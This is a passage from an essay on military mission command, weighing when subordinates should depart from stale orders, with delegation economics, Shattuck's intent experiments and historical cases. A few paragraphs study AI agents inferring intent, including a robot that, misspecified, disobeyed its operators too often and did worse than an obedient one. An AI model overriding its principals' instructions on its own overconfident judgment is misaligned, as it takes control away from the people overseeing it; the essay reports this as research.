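The risk of disrupting coordination weakens the case for acting on intent most when the subordinate is a weak judge, because there is little gain to offset the disruption. If c is larger than qV, acting on intent isn't justified, however stale the order is. This supports the Army's practice of keeping tight control of river crossings. But if obeying a stale order could mean firing on the battalion, even a weak judge should be ready to depart from it.

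These thresholds are for a policy covering many orders. A captain who already suspects that a particular order is stale needs to be much more than 14% sure before leaving the bridge. With the original numbers, the captain should leave only if at least 61% sure that the order is stale when q is 0.8, or 82% sure when q is 0.34.

Sometimes the purpose should almost certainly take priority over the order. The U.S. Army's manual describes the American paratroopers who dropped into Sicily in July 1943 to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea. Winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found and cut communications lines, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. The plan had plainly failed, so p was close to 1, and there was little coordination left to disrupt. Under those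 conditions, almost any sensible initiative is better than waiting. The example is less useful for harder cases, in which half the plan is still working.

### Asking first

A captain with a working radio can also ask. Suppose the captain asks on every occasion when they would otherwise have departed, and each question costs w in delay. Suppose too that the commander always answers correctly and can rearrange the other units, so that no coordination cost remains. The value is then

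> Asking = V − w[(1 − p)e + p]

With 20% of orders stale, and e and c as before, this comes to 1 − 0.28w. The good judge gets 0.852 by acting alone, so asking is better unless each delay loses more than about 0.53 of the operation's value. Without a radio, the weak judge does best by obeying, which yields 0.80, so asking is better unless each delay loses more than about 0.71. When the radio is dead and waiting would forfeit everything, asking is the worst choice for both.

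Assuming perfect answers is optimistic, because the commander has to rely on a description from someone who may be under fire. If the answers are right only 70% of the time, the good judge should ask only when the loss from delay is less than about 0.23. For AI agents, this part of the calculation is mostly guesswork. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors knew, no one had systematically tested asking for clarification when the user's intent is imperfect and changing.

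Urgency also makes a superior's answers worse. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, show that a superior with little time before an opportunity expires will investigate a proposal only briefly and is more likely to approve it unchecked. When time is short, then, the delay from asking does more harm and the answer is less reliable, which is a good reason for the Army to make urgency the main test of whether to call.

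### What economists add about delegation

The threshold model treats a subordinate's judgment as fixed, but in Aghion and Tirole's theory it depends partly on who has the authority to decide. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a matter will usually approve what an informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

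In one model of delegation, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that neither understands at first. Each can work to find out what the projects are worth, and they may prefer different ones. If only one finds out, that person's choice goes ahead. If both do, the one with formal authority decides. Giving away formal authority therefore has a direct effect only when both are informed, and that effect hurts the boss. The boss benefits indirectly, because subordinates who can't be overruled have more reason to find things out.

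Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boss's favourite project is worth 1 to the boss, the subordinate's favourite is worth 0.9 to the boss on average, and each has a 50% chance of becoming informed. Not counting the effort of investigating, the boss can expect 0.725 by keeping authority and 0.70 by delegating it. If delegating raises the subordinate's chance of being informed to 80% and lowers the boss's to 40%, because the boss has less reason to investigate, delegating is worth 0.80. But if the subordinate's favourite is worth only 0.6 to the boss, delegating yields 0.56 even with the subordinate's extra effort, compared with 0.65 for keeping authority.

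A captain who expects headquarters to overrule any suggestion has little reason to scout a ford. Prince William similarly complained in 1858 that superiors stepped in too early. An army that wants its captains to develop good judgment may therefore have to let them make decisions while their judgment is still imperfect.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which subordinates start work without approval and the boss can stop them later, but at a cost, so the boss will do so only when the stakes are high enough. This is much like the Army's preference for subordinates who report what they intend to do and carry on unless forbidden.

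*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating a decision with asking the better-informed person for advice and then deciding. Delegation is better so long as the conflict between the boss's aims and the other person's is not too large relative to the boss's uncertainty. People with different aims slant their advice, and a boss who knows this discounts it, so some of the information is lost even over a good radio. Keeping a veto is usually worse for the boss than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. But decision rights also affect what people bother to learn. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with the power to decide learns only which action suits the expert, whereas one who must give advice may sometimes gather information equally useful to both the expert and the boss.

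Stating intent helps a subordinate who is unsure what the commander wants. It helps much less when the subordinate knows what the commander wants but would prefer something else, such as a captain who values the company's safety above the battalion's crossing. Neither the threshold model nor the four-step argument accounts for this case.

In *Disobedience and Authority*, Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník (2006) describe the traditional rule as keeping decisions at the top when coordination matters and passing them down when local expertise is critical. They show that managers may also leave decisions to workers simply because they cannot enforce orders. Workers who are costly to replace get more freedom, even if they know no more than the manager. So an organisation's decision to give people discretion is weak evidence that the discretion does any good.

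A little resistance may be useful even from subordinates who know nothing their superiors don't. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) presents a model in which an informed manager chooses a project and an uninformed subordinate carries it out. In the model, some disagreement between them can prevent bad decisions and make the manager's orders more believable.

### Treating the order as evidence

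So far the captain has had to obey the order or set it aside. The captain can also treat it as a clue to what the commander wanted.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for robots. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function, a numerical score for the robot to maximise. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she never considers lava. A robot that maximises the score as written may drive into lava if that is the quickest route.

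Their alternative assumes that designers tend to write scores that produce good behaviour *in the setting they have in mind*. On a lawn without lava, a score that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour as the one Alice wrote. So her score is good evidence that she dislikes driving on grass, but no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

The same reasoning works for the captain, who has received the order "hold the bridge" without a reason. Before the order came, the captain thought there was a 50% chance that the commander wanted to cross at the bridge, a 30% chance that the commander wanted to stop the enemy escaping over it, and a 20% chance that the commander wanted to capture a supply dump on a nearby hill. Holding the bridge would serve either of the first two aims well. Suppose a commander with one of those aims would give this order nine times in ten, and a commander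 who wanted the dump only one time in ten. Multiply each starting chance by the chance of the order:

| Possible purpose | Before the order | Chance of this order | Product | After the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at the bridge | 50% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 61% |
| Stop the enemy escaping | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 | 36% |
| Capture the supply dump | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 3% |

Each entry in the last column is a product divided by the sum of the products, 0.74. The order nearly rules out the supply dump, but crossing and blocking remain in the ratio of five to three, as before. While everything goes to plan, the captain doesn't need to know which is right. At dawn, with the battalion at the ford, the captain should leave if the purpose is crossing and stay if it is blocking. The order alone doesn't settle which to do, but the phrase "so that the battalion can cross at dawn" does. Without that phrase,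 the captain might do best to leave a platoon at the bridge and take the rest upstream, which is tolerable under either purpose.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot hedges in a similar way, by choosing the route with the best outcome under the worst plausible reading of the score. In simulations on small maps, it avoided lava better than a robot that took the score literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every patch of ground as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot then had a fair chance of meeting lava mislabelled as a target, and the hedging robot had a harder inference to make because the score no longer depended on the raw sensor readings in a simple way.

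This caution would also make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold, because Alice's score doesn't cover gold either. The Army wants its captains to seize unexpected opportunities, but this method gives them no reason to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Their experiment doesn't distinguish stale instructions from incomplete ones. Alice's instruction was incomplete if the lava was there all along, and stale if a volcano erupted after she wrote it. The inference is the same in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the setting she imagined and the one the robot is in. Researchers have since built a benchmark for language-model agents on the same idea, that instructions are evidence of what the user wants.

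More instructions provide more evidence of the purpose behind them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines scores that designers wrote separately for different settings, treating each as an observation of the same underlying aim. Similarly, a captain who has served under one commander in several operations has more evidence of that commander's aims than a newcomer does.

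Inference can also make a subordinate overconfident. When Milli and colleagues gave their robot a model that left out something the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could end up worse off than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now. One of their methods does this by having the robot follow the first order if it would be the best action under at least one possible set of preferences. A captain who doesn't know about the artillery plan is like the robot with the missing consideration, and may feel most confident about leaving when leaving is most dangerous.

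A subordinate can also read too much into an instruction. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared robots that assume people just pursue their goals with robots that assume people choose their actions to teach. They proved that wrongly assuming someone is teaching is a worse mistake than wrongly assuming they aren't. They also tested the robots on data from sixty people who moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would watch. Even when people were trying to teach, the robots that assumed teaching were no better at working out which tiles were safe. A captain would make the same mistake by concluding, from an order that doesn't mention the ford, that the commander wants the company to avoid it.

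## Do subordinates understand intent as their commanders mean it?

A stated purpose helps only if the subordinate understands it as the commander meant it. Lawrence Shattuck tested whether subordinates do in the 1990s, with serving American battalions working from orders they had written themselves. Company commanders made the decision their battalion commander wanted in between a third and a half of cases, depending on how strictly one defines a match.

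### Four battalions and 32 decisions

Two of the battalions were armoured, one was mechanised infantry and one was a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, taken from a real scenario at the National Training Center, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write their own order, with maps and a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs and brief them back. The battalion commanders knew the study was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising how to develop orders.

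An investigator read all these orders and wrote two surprise situation reports for each battalion. In one, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The orders were stale rather than incomplete, but the statement of intent still contained enough information to guide a response in both cases.

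The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do. The company commanders then talked through their decisions on camera, and the battalion commanders watched the tapes and judged whether the decisions matched their intent. Former battalion commanders from outside the units also watched and commented on how each battalion handled intent.

Sixteen company commanders each made decisions on two reports, and their battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions. Shattuck and Woods then struck out six of the 17, leaving 11. In three of the six, the company commander had stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because he had misread the situation. In the other three, the battalion commander had accepted a decision substantially different from his own because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

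Excluding the accidental matches seems right, because a captain who misreads the battle and happens to do the right thing may not do so again. Excluding the other three is more doubtful. Shattuck and Woods want intent to define a range of acceptable solutions, and a battalion commander who accepts an unexpected plan has arguably found it within that range. The choice of which matches to exclude affects how readily subordinates should act on intent. The last column below uses the earlier threshold calculation, with the same invented values for needless departures and coordination burdens.

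| Way of counting | Matches out of 32 | Share | Orders that must be stale before acting on intent is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the battalion commanders accepted | 17 | 53% | 20% |
| Without the three accidental matches | 14 | 44% | 25% |
| Also without the three that differed in substance | 11 | 34% | 31% |

### How captains got it right or wrong

The captains who matched their commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion's order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. Those who didn't match it generally didn't mention the statement.

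Captains should probably reread the intent when a plan fails, but the experiment doesn't prove that doing so improved anyone's decision. A careful officer may both consult the order and decide well without the first causing the second.

Several of the failures came from a lack of tactical skill or attention more than from misunderstanding the commander, so a better statement of intent would not have helped much. One captain decided to move his company to a new position without enough time to get there, and in the scenario the enemy would have struck its flank on the way. Others had information about enemy units in front of them but didn't work it into their picture of the battle.

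A few captains wanted more information before they would act. Some others stuck to their assigned mission when something major and unexpected happened on a neighbouring part of the battlefield, even though it put the battalion's larger goals at risk. They knew about the event and had the purpose in writing. This is the failure that a statement of intent should do most to prevent.

Some disagreements were about vocabulary. For instance, a battalion commander might use "delay" to mean giving up ground gradually to slow the enemy, while a captain takes it to mean holding the ground for as long as possible. Both could read the same order and not discover the misunderstanding until the enemy arrives.

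### How much weight the 34% can bear

With only 32 decisions, a standard calculation of sampling error puts the true rate anywhere from about 20% to 52%, even on the strict count. The uncertainty is larger than that because the calculation treats the decisions as independent. They came from 16 people serving under four battalion commanders, so one commander who wrote badly could have worsened eight results.

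The experiment also measured success by what the battalion commander expected, which isn't always what would have worked, so a captain with better judgment than the commander would have scored badly. The commander and the captain read the same situation report, but in a real battle the captain can see things the commander cannot, and the best decision may be one the commander would never have predicted.

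All four battalions were from the same army and the same period. Their commanders' statements of intent often set out the method in great detail, as was common in the 1990s. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 statements in that period, ranging from 21 to 484 words. The results therefore reflect intent as officers wrote it then, and shorter statements limited to purpose and end state might have worked better.

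The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group that received only tasks. Every company commander had a statement of intent, so nobody can tell whether the statements raised the match rate from 10% to 34% or had no effect.

In a laboratory study, *Command Style and Team Performance in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks*, Clancy, Elliot and colleagues (2003) had teams of a leader and two subordinates fight a simulated forest fire. Teams did markedly better when leaders had to communicate their intentions and let subordinates choose the actions than when leaders had to order specific actions. The first arrangement also spread the mental work more evenly and made more use of what subordinates knew about their own part of the fire. But it gave subordinates both a purpose and the right to decide, so the study can't separate their effects. The advantage may have come mostly from freeing an overloaded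 leader, which would help even if subordinates understood the leader's aims only roughly.

No one appears to have repeated Shattuck's experiment with other battalions. Later researchers have mostly developed new ways to measure how well people understand intent, or compared different ways of stating it.

His design also covers only one step, from battalion to company, while the U.S. Army wants soldiers two levels down to understand the commander's intent. If each level interpreted the intent correctly 80% of the time, and errors were never corrected, it would be understood correctly two levels down in 64% of cases and three levels down in 51%. *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent* (Whitworth and Hone, 2007) proposed a way to measure this loss in the British Army. A brigade commander would read orders written by subordinates two and three levels down, and mark on a line from "minimally"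 to "totally" how well each conveyed the original intent. Eight to ten detailed questions about matters such as urgency and boundaries would then help locate any misunderstanding. The paper describes a plan for an experiment in a real command setting and reports no results.

### The commander wrote the intent for a different battle

Shattuck raises a problem that better wording can't entirely solve. Commanders write their intent before the fighting, based on how they expect the battle to go. If it goes that way, the plan is enough. Subordinates need the statement of intent only when the battle goes differently, and by then the situation in which the commander wrote it no longer exists.

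So intent can go stale even when the commander still wants the same result, because the words no longer settle what to do.

The battalion commander at the river wanted "the whole battalion over the river by sunrise, ready to fight on the other side". The commander pictured a crossing over a sound bridge, where those two goals didn't conflict, and so never said whether moving the whole battalion mattered more than finishing by sunrise. But suppose the battalion has to use a ford so soft that only half the vehicles can cross by sunrise. The captain helping to control the crossing could know the commander's statement by heart and still not know which goal to put first. The engineer Alice made a similar omission when she left lava out of her robot's score.

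One remedy is for commanders to state their priorities as well as their goals. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) tested this in a simulated law-enforcement task, reported in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*. Some statements of intent listed the specific actions the commander preferred, while others gave the values by which subordinates should rank actions. When missions changed unexpectedly, subordinates agreed more closely with the commander about what to do if they had received the values.

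To measure agreement, the researchers had people rank possible courses of action, then correlated the subordinates' rankings with the commander's. On one common correlation scale, identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed rankings score −1. If a commander ranks four options and a subordinate swaps only the middle two, the score is 0.8. This avoids some of the trouble over Shattuck's three disputed cases because a subordinate who is "thinking along the right lines" gets partial credit, but the score still measures agreement with the commander rather than success.

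At the river, the commander might add a statement of values: "I would rather have half the battalion across on time than all of it late." That sentence would still be useful if the bridge, the ford and the captain's task all changed. It could go stale only if the commander's priorities changed.

Angus Fletcher and Lieutenant Colonel Tom Gaines give similar advice in Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory*, based on experience with special operations teams. They think commanders too often issue two priorities at once, such as taking a hill and not losing any soldiers, and want them to rank the two. "Take the hill, with as few losses as possible" and "lose nobody, but take the hill if you can" contain the same aims, but a captain under heavy fire should respond to them in opposite ways.

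The tone of the statement may matter as well. Hayne, Troup and Li (2013), in *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, gave teams in a computer game one of two statements of intent. They expected a goal stated with what they call an authoritative expression to be easier to remember, and so to give team members a more similar picture of the task. Teams given that version did significantly better on measures of how they worked together. But a team can work well together and still not choose what an absent commander would have chosen.

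### Imparting presence

Even a statement with clear priorities covers only the trade-offs its author thought of. Shattuck argues that subordinates should know how their commander thinks so that they can work out the rest. *Communicating intent* tells them what the commander wants from one operation, while *imparting presence* develops their own way of making decisions over many operations until it resembles the commander's.

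Shattuck believed that the U.S. Army had borrowed the statement of intent from the Germans without the habits that made it work, such as trust and close personal knowledge of each subordinate. He advised commanders to start imparting presence on the day they take command. They should make clear what they value and why, and reward people accordingly. He also advised them to set the limits within which subordinates may act freely, and to explain both the reason for a task and how they reached their decision. They should check often that subordinates have understood, and adjust to individuals, since some officers need more detailed instructions.

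Explaining how one reached a decision is probably the most useful of these when orders go stale. Suppose that, during an exercise months earlier, the battalion commander gave up a good crossing because it would have split the battalion overnight, and told the captains why. A captain who heard that knows something about how this commander weighs speed against keeping the force together, and can apply it to a river neither of them has seen before.

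But Shattuck's own results give little support to the idea that presence grows with familiarity. The captains had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those with longer service showed no clear advantage in matching their commander's intent. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect, but if months of shared work reliably taught captains how their commander thought, the results should have shown some sign of it. Perhaps commanders and captains mostly work together when the plan is holding, so they seldom learn what the other would do when it fails.

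More communication doesn't guarantee understanding either, as an exercise in Singapore in 2006 showed. *Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) describes two groups of mostly Singaporean officers who played the headquarters of an international peace-enforcement force and its brigades. One group had only text chat, email, a shared drive and face-to-face meetings. The other also had voice and video calls, shared maps, whiteboards and documents that several people could edit together. At three points, participants judged whether statements about the situation and the commander's intent were true or false. One true statement was that sharing information with aid organisations fitted the commander's wish to avoid civilian casualties.

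The researchers scored how well participants could tell true statements from false ones, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The group with fewer tools averaged 1.35 and the group with more tools averaged 0.49. For someone with no bias towards answering "true" or "false", those scores correspond to judging about 75% and 60% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The tools may not be the cause. Two-thirds of the first group had served in peacekeeping or similar operations before, compared with 18% of those in the second group who answered the question. The observers wrote new statements during each run, so the statements may have been harder for one group than the other. Observers also thought the first commander had a stronger presence in the headquarters. That commander gave one officer the sole job of making sure, largely by talking to people, that everyone down to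 the brigades understood the intent. The second commander pushed the staff to use every feature of the software, which may have overwhelmed them.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in their answers, even though one understood the intent much less well. A captain who has misunderstood the commander may therefore see no reason to try to reach headquarters before leaving the bridge.

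### What training changes

Shattuck found that American military schools taught officers to write statements of intent but gave almost no practice in communicating, interpreting or acting on them. He turned his experiment into an exercise to provide that practice. It requires an order from a higher headquarters, a video camera, a recorder and a television.

1. The commander and staff write an order and brief it to the subordinate commanders, who write their own orders and brief them back.
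2. The unit's executive officer, its second-in-command, writes three to five situation reports. In each, the task has become impossible or has succeeded unexpectedly, but the commander's intent still applies.
3. The commander reasons aloud on camera about what each subordinate should do.
4. Each subordinate does the same, separately.
5. They watch the recordings together, and the executive officer helps them find where their reasoning differs.

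The last step is meant to uncover the reasoning behind the officers' answers, because two officers may choose the same action for incompatible reasons, as in the experiment's three accidental matches. The executive officer looks for differences in how they use doctrinal terms, how much uncertainty they will tolerate, how heavily they rely on written orders and how they balance freedom against coordination. A backbrief would miss most of these differences, because a captain can repeat the plan perfectly without revealing what they would do if it failed.

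Shattuck predicted that the exercise would bring dramatic improvement in units with a healthy climate. The four battalion commanders in his study said they had learned a great deal, but he did not test whether their captains did better afterwards.

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a similar but simpler exercise. They distinguish explicit intent, the words of the statement, from implicit intent, which includes the leader's unstated expectations, limits and idea of a good solution. Two commanders could issue identical statements and mean different things. To bring out the implicit part, they designed a folding pocket card that guides a short discussion. The leader invents a scenario and asks "what if" questions. Subordinates give their answers and reasons, and the leader explains how these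 compare with what the leader would want.

In one sample scenario, the leader's intent is "Mission first. People always." A deployed soldier is having trouble in his marriage but doing his job well. A comrade back from leave has seen the soldier's wife flirting with other men in a bar, and asks the leader whether to tell him. The answer might change if the soldier is about to go on leave himself. The written intent is compatible with almost any answer, so subordinates can learn what their leader means by it only by hearing the leader work through the case.

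The trial involved 166 soldiers in 49 teams at three locations. Some were captains on a course, and the researchers assigned their groups and leaders at random. Others came from operational units and worked with their usual team where possible. After about 25 minutes learning the method, each group spent 45 to 75 minutes discussing one tactical and one social scenario. Before and after the discussion, participants answered questions about group cohesion on five-point scales. The researchers compared subordinates' answers with their leader's to see how far they shared an understanding of the leader's intent.

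Cohesion and agreement with the leader both rose significantly, but Orvis and colleagues give no effect sizes. Seventy per cent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent. On average, participants rated the method's usefulness at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction with it at 3.67. Those who felt they had learned more about the leader's intent were more satisfied, and perceived learning accounted for 36% of the variation in satisfaction scores.

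There was no control group, so some of the improvement might have come from an hour of talk about anything, or from answering the same kind of questions twice. The leaders may also have moved towards their subordinates' views, which would still count as agreement. And nobody then tested, as Shattuck had, what the teams would do when a plan failed.

Shattuck found that up to 21 months of serving together had no visible effect on his captains, but here an hour spent on hypothetical cases brought people closer to the thinking of a leader some of them had only just been assigned. People may learn what a commander means by discussing situations where the plan no longer determines what to do, though this is a guess, because the two studies measured different things.

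Fletcher and Gaines, writing for the Modern War Institute, add a check on whether the plan has failed at all, which the other two exercises lack. They advise a subordinate who feels alarmed to vividly recall succeeding in a similar situation. If the subordinate's pulse then settles, they recommend keeping to the original objective, and if it stays high, revising the plan to fit its purpose. They report trying their methods with special forces, conventional units and civilians, but give no results. The step might keep some frightened people from departing from the plan needlessly, but it would not help a captain who feels calm while guarding a bridge that the battalion no longer needs.

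Shattuck's exercise has its own limitation, because its rules require the commander's intent to remain valid in every situation report. Captains practise giving up the task while keeping the purpose, but they never face a case in which the purpose no longer applies either. An executive officer could easily add a report in which the brigade has called off the offensive and crossing would only strand the battalion on the far bank.

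## Do forces and organisations that delegate this way do better?

Armies adopted mission command because they believed it wins battles, but wars provide poor evidence of this. Nobody assigns command styles to armies at random, and the side that delegated more usually had other advantages too. Aid agencies and manufacturers provide better measurements. These suggest that letting people on the spot decide is most valuable when conditions change unpredictably, but they measure delegation as a whole and can't isolate the effect of a stated purpose.

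### What the war record can show

Martin van Creveld made the best-known historical case for delegating this way in *Command in War* (1985). He concluded that the most successful armies left junior commanders considerable latitude. Sonnenberger (2014), in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, similarly credits Prussia's swift victory over France in 1870 to army commanders who acted on their own initiative.

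In the campaigns that admirers of delegation like to cite, other things could explain much of the result.

| Campaign | What admirers credit | What else helped the same side |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1870 | Prussian commanders repeatedly got around the French flanks without waiting for orders | The French had better rifles but reacted passively, and Prussia mobilised faster and had better artillery |
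| France, 1940 | German commanders chose for themselves how to cross the river Meuse | German aircraft dominated the crossing, and the Allies had sent their best troops into Belgium |
| Sinai, 1967 | Israeli officers pressed on when plans changed | Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | Ukrainian junior leaders improvised | Many Russian soldiers learned of the invasion only hours beforehand, and their supply columns stalled |

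The German victory of 1940 did a lot to spread the doctrine. Rosseels (2012), in *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century*, quotes the instructions that Kurt Zeitzler, chief of staff of a German armoured group, gave on 13 May of that year. He told the divisions to get completely across the Meuse and left the method entirely to them. But he gave no reason for the crossing, so even this famous example provides little evidence about whether stating a purpose helps.

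Anyone who credits the doctrine with these victories must also explain the defeats. The German army taught *Auftragstaktik* before both world wars and lost them. Israel's army had much the same habits of command in October 1973 as in 1967, yet its first large counterattack in Sinai failed badly.

Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) compares how the American, British and Israeli armies adopted mission command, and explains the gap between their doctrine and their practice largely by each army's culture. The comparison is useful for an army that wants to adopt mission command, but it can't show how much mission command helps in battle. It covers only three armies, and they differed in size, recruitment and enemies.

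The war in Ukraine is no easier to interpret. In the opening weeks, small Ukrainian units often acted without detailed orders, but they were also defending their own country, with help from Western intelligence, against an enemy that had expected little resistance. Both armies have changed a great deal since then. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes DELTA, a Ukrainian system that began as a digital map and now serves the whole military. In the paper's opening scene, presented as modern mission command, software identifies a suspicious armoured column and a captain near Bakhmut requests a strike through DELTA. If the strike succeeds, the software has contributed at least as much as the captain's freedom to act.

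Authors who want to teach mission command naturally choose cases in which it worked. Finney and Klug (2016) edited one such collection, the U.S. Army anthology *Mission Command in the 21st Century*, because there were signs that the Army did not fully understand or practise the concept. Its cases include a riot at a bridge in Bosnia and the armoured "Thunder Run" into Baghdad in 2003, and its foreword presents them as examples to emulate. They may be good teaching material, but nobody can estimate a success rate from them without a list of occasions on which subordinates departed from their orders, including those that went badly and that nobody wanted to write up.

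Loose definitions make the problem worse. In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, Stahel complains that varying interpretations have led writers on the subject into "choose-your-own-adventure". If historians call a departure from orders "initiative" when it succeeds and "insubordination" when it fails, the doctrine will appear successful regardless of the results.

### Steinmetz and François

Two German generals show how initiative can damage a larger plan, even when the general wins the battle.

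Helmuth von Moltke planned to cross the river Saar on a wide front on 9 August 1870, pin down the French army and send German forces around its flanks. According to an account republished by Weapons and Warfare, Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, who commanded First Army, was impatient for the glory of attacking first and wilfully disobeyed Moltke by sending his men south onto roads reserved for Second Army. On 6 August the Germans found French troops on the heights near Spicheren and mistook them for a rearguard. One of Steinmetz's divisions attacked and ran into a whole French corps. Other German units marched towards the sound of the guns, and the Germans won, but they suffered heavy losses in a battle Moltke had not planned.

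Steinmetz knew his assigned roads from Moltke's directives. It is less clear how much Moltke had told him about the plan to turn the French flanks. If Moltke told him little, Steinmetz knew his task but not its purpose, like the captain who knows only "hold the bridge". But he left his assigned roads because he wanted to fight sooner, not because events had made his orders stale.

Moltke offered the best defence in his history of the war, where he wrote that nobody had foreseen the battle, but that a tactical victory rarely fails to fit into a strategic plan. The fighting had stopped a French corps from escaping unharmed and had put the Germans in touch with the enemy's main force. This judgement is generous, and perhaps was easier to make after the war was won. He had lost patience with Steinmetz much sooner, and Larousse's *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz* records that Moltke relieved him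 for insubordination before Metz.

Hermann von François commanded a corps in East Prussia in August 1914. His superior, Maximilian von Prittwitz, had well over 200,000 men to face two Russian armies. According to The Prussian Machine's *Battles*, Prittwitz planned to concentrate quickly near Insterburg, leave one corps to watch the south, and send François forward to plug a gap at Stallupönen. When the Russians crossed the frontier on 17 August, François fought them there. Prittwitz ordered him to withdraw, and François replied that he would do so when he had beaten the Russians.

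Accounts of the result differ in emphasis. *Peebles Profiles Episode XIX Hermann von François* calls it a surprising victory in which François inflicted 5,000 casualties and took 3,000 prisoners before he obeyed and withdrew fifteen miles. Hear Myself Talk History's *General Francois will withdraw when he has defeated the Russians!* describes his outnumbered force as in danger of envelopment in several places by the end of the day, when he ordered a retreat. Both accounts could be true. Prittwitz had only four corps for his main plan, and François had risked one of them on a battle that was unnecessary for that plan.

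François knew what his commander wanted him to do, because the order said so. It is harder to establish whether he knew why, but a corps commander sent ahead of a concentrating army could probably have guessed. One defence of his decision is that he believed breaking off the fight would be deadly, and a general in the middle of a battle may well judge that better than a headquarters far behind it. But he was also reluctant to give up any Prussian soil, which was his own preference.

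The other defence is that his disobedience worked. At Tannenberg, later that month, François twice disobeyed direct orders from Erich Ludendorff, the new chief of staff, and *Who's Who* says that this contributed to the crushing defeat of a Russian army. But a good result doesn't prove that the decision was good, and the disobedience left Ludendorff distrustful of him. The threshold calculation leaves out this loss of trust, which may mean that a subordinate who departs from orders, even successfully, gets less freedom next time.

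Steinmetz wanted to be first and François wanted to hold his ground, so a clearer statement of intent would probably not have stopped either man.

### The case for more coordination

Germany's campaign in the west in 1914 is a better test of the doctrine because it involved the whole command system, not only one headstrong general. Three armies on the German right wing were to sweep through Belgium and northern France and envelop the enemy. They had to advance as a continuous front on a tight schedule.

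Sonnenberger explains that this was very different from 1870, when Prussian forces moved towards the enemy until one of them made contact. That force held the enemy in front while its neighbours marched towards the gunfire and attacked the flank. Commanders could use their initiative without much coordination because they only had to follow the noise. By 1914 the plan had changed, but the main German manuals did not reflect this, and Sonnenberger found no evidence that officers had discussed what the change meant for command.

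The German commanders' reporting habits made things worse. Doctrine excused them from reporting during a battle, and many saw little point in telling the supreme command or their neighbours what they were doing. Their communications were also too slow and carried too little information. On the evening of 8 September, Karl von Bülow, commanding Second Army, learned that French troops had broken through part of his line. He ordered three corps on his right to fall back fifteen to twenty kilometres without consulting First Army beside him, although there was already a gap between the two armies. Sonnenberger, drawing on the historian Holger Herwig, treats this decision as the one that led to the end of the German offensive.

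Bülow was responding to a real danger, and withdrawal may have been sensible on his own part of the front, but it undid the plan for several armies. Initiative was only part of the cause. Sonnenberger also blames an unclear plan, a poor command structure and weak communications. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik* attributes German failures that summer to leadership problems and a "misapplication" of the doctrine. That may be fair, but failures can't be evidence against the doctrine if every one is classed as a misapplication.

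Anthony King, a British scholar who has studied modern divisional headquarters, argues that the need for coordination has since grown. In his view, twentieth-century mission command was individualist, in that a general gave each subordinate a mission and let them fight fairly independently. A modern division has to combine ground troops with artillery, aircraft, drones, electronic warfare and cyber operations over a much larger area. A brigade that improvises may move out of reach of its air defence or into an area that someone else is about to bombard. King therefore wants command to be more collective, with commanders, deputies and staffs sharing decisions and staying in close touch as the operation develops.

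This is a strong argument against giving every captain a free hand, but a weaker one against telling captains the purpose. Closely coordinated plans also go stale, and when one does, units that know what the coordination was for have a better chance of restoring it. The U.S. Army already tells commanders to keep tight control where timing matters most. King's approach would have served the battalion at the river well until the company's radio failed, because collective decisions require working communications. Jamming in Ukraine has shown how easily an enemy can interrupt them.

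The 1914 campaign also suggests that reporting matters as much as restraint. If Bülow had told the neighbouring First Army what he was about to do, it might at least have adjusted. Subordinates can act on their own initiative and still keep others informed if they have the means, and the U.S. Army now requires them to report any departure from orders as soon as possible.

### How far armies practise what they teach

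If an army professes mission command but its officers don't practise it, its record is weak evidence of whether the doctrine works. Most Americans who have looked at this from inside the force think practice falls short.

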